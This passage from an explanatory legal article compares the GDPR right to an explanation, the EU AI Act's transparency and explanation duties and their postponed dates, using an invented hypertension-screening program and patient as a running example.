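The judgment applies only when a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. If a doctor considers the program's flag and then decides whether to order a test, the judgment probably doesn't apply. However, in the 2023 SCHUFA case, the same court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else draws strongly on it. The judgment may therefore still apply if the doctor orders the test whenever the flag appears.

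Patients the program doesn't flag are a harder case, because a human may never make a decision about them. If the cutoff is 0.4 and the invented patient scores 0.33, the program doesn't prompt anyone to consider testing her. She could argue that the program alone denied her the test, and the hospital could reply that her doctor was always free to order it. If the hospital did let the program decide alone, the GDPR's stricter rule on health data would also apply. It generally allows such decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

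Where the right does apply, it is unclear whether a short rule set counts as a "complex" formula. The judges objected to formulas and step-by-step descriptions because people can't easily understand them, and CURB-65 in plain English is both concise and intelligible. The Python code of the hypertension program is short, but most patients could make nothing of a name like `sum_enc_during_htn_meds_4_plus`. A letter would serve the invented patient better:

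> We used your blood pressure readings, prescriptions and diagnoses. Your score was 0.33, and we suggest the test at 0.4 or above. Your record includes low potassium and a potassium supplement. If either entry had been missing, your score would have been 0.73 and we would have suggested the test.

She would reasonably ask why low potassium counts against her, and the hospital would have no medical answer. The judgment entitles her to know the procedure and principles, but not to see evidence that they are medically sound. However, the right exists so that people can contest decisions, and this letter would give her a strong argument against the decision.

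The requirement to explain what the company actually did favors readable programs. The account of "equal weighting" that CK received did not match the assessment that lost her the contract. An approximate explanation, such as one from LIME, could have the same fault. Still, the judgment doesn't require a readable model. The owner of a random forest can change one of a patient's inputs, run the forest again and truthfully report the new result.

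### The AI Act and medical devices

The European Union's AI Act places further duties on high-risk AI systems. Its recitals exclude software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so a CURB-65 calculator would probably fall outside the Act. GPT-4o and an optimizer produced the hypertension program's rules and numbers, so its developers couldn't easily claim that exclusion, however short the program is.

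EU law classes a medical device that contains AI as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation generally requires this assessment for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. European law has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. The hypertension program could therefore be exempt from device rules in the United States and still be a high-risk AI system in the EU.

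Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight, among other things. This list is similar to the FDA's, and the code again provides only a small part of the required information.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has a significant adverse effect on them. If they ask, the organization using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one applies even when a person makes the final decision. But it covers only uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education and access to essential services. The list includes emergency patient triage and systems that public authorities use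 to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, but not diagnostic programs that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. A public health service that used a diagnostic program to ration appointments might therefore have to give patients an explanation, while an ordinary clinic using it for diagnosis would not.

The EU has postponed most of these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which it published on July 24, 2026. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

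| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that developers are meant to follow. By October 2026 they had published only one of these standards, on quality management.

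It is less clear when the right to an explanation takes effect. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* delays the sections of the Act that define high-risk systems and regulate their providers and users. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since August 2, 2026. But it refers to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk won't apply until December 2027, so patients may have little chance of using the right before then.

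### Which document answers which rule

A developer or hospital that has to comply with these rules would need several documents for the same program:

| Rule | What it asks for | Document that answers it | How the code helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on independent review | Purpose, inputs, method, data, validation, and facts about the patient | Labeling for doctors, plus a display for each patient | Shows the method and which steps applied |
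| HTI-1, until HTI-5 takes effect | Developer, funding, intended and out-of-scope uses, training and test data | Model card in the record software | Very little |
| GDPR, for solely automated decisions | Which data the hospital used, and the procedure it actually applied | Short letter to the patient | Shows what would have changed the result |
| AI Act, Article 13, from August 2028 for medical devices | Information that lets users interpret and properly use the output | Instructions for use | Supports the description of how the program works |
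| AI Act, Article 86, for Annex III uses | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Written explanation from the organization that used the system | Shows how the program reached its output, but not how staff used it |
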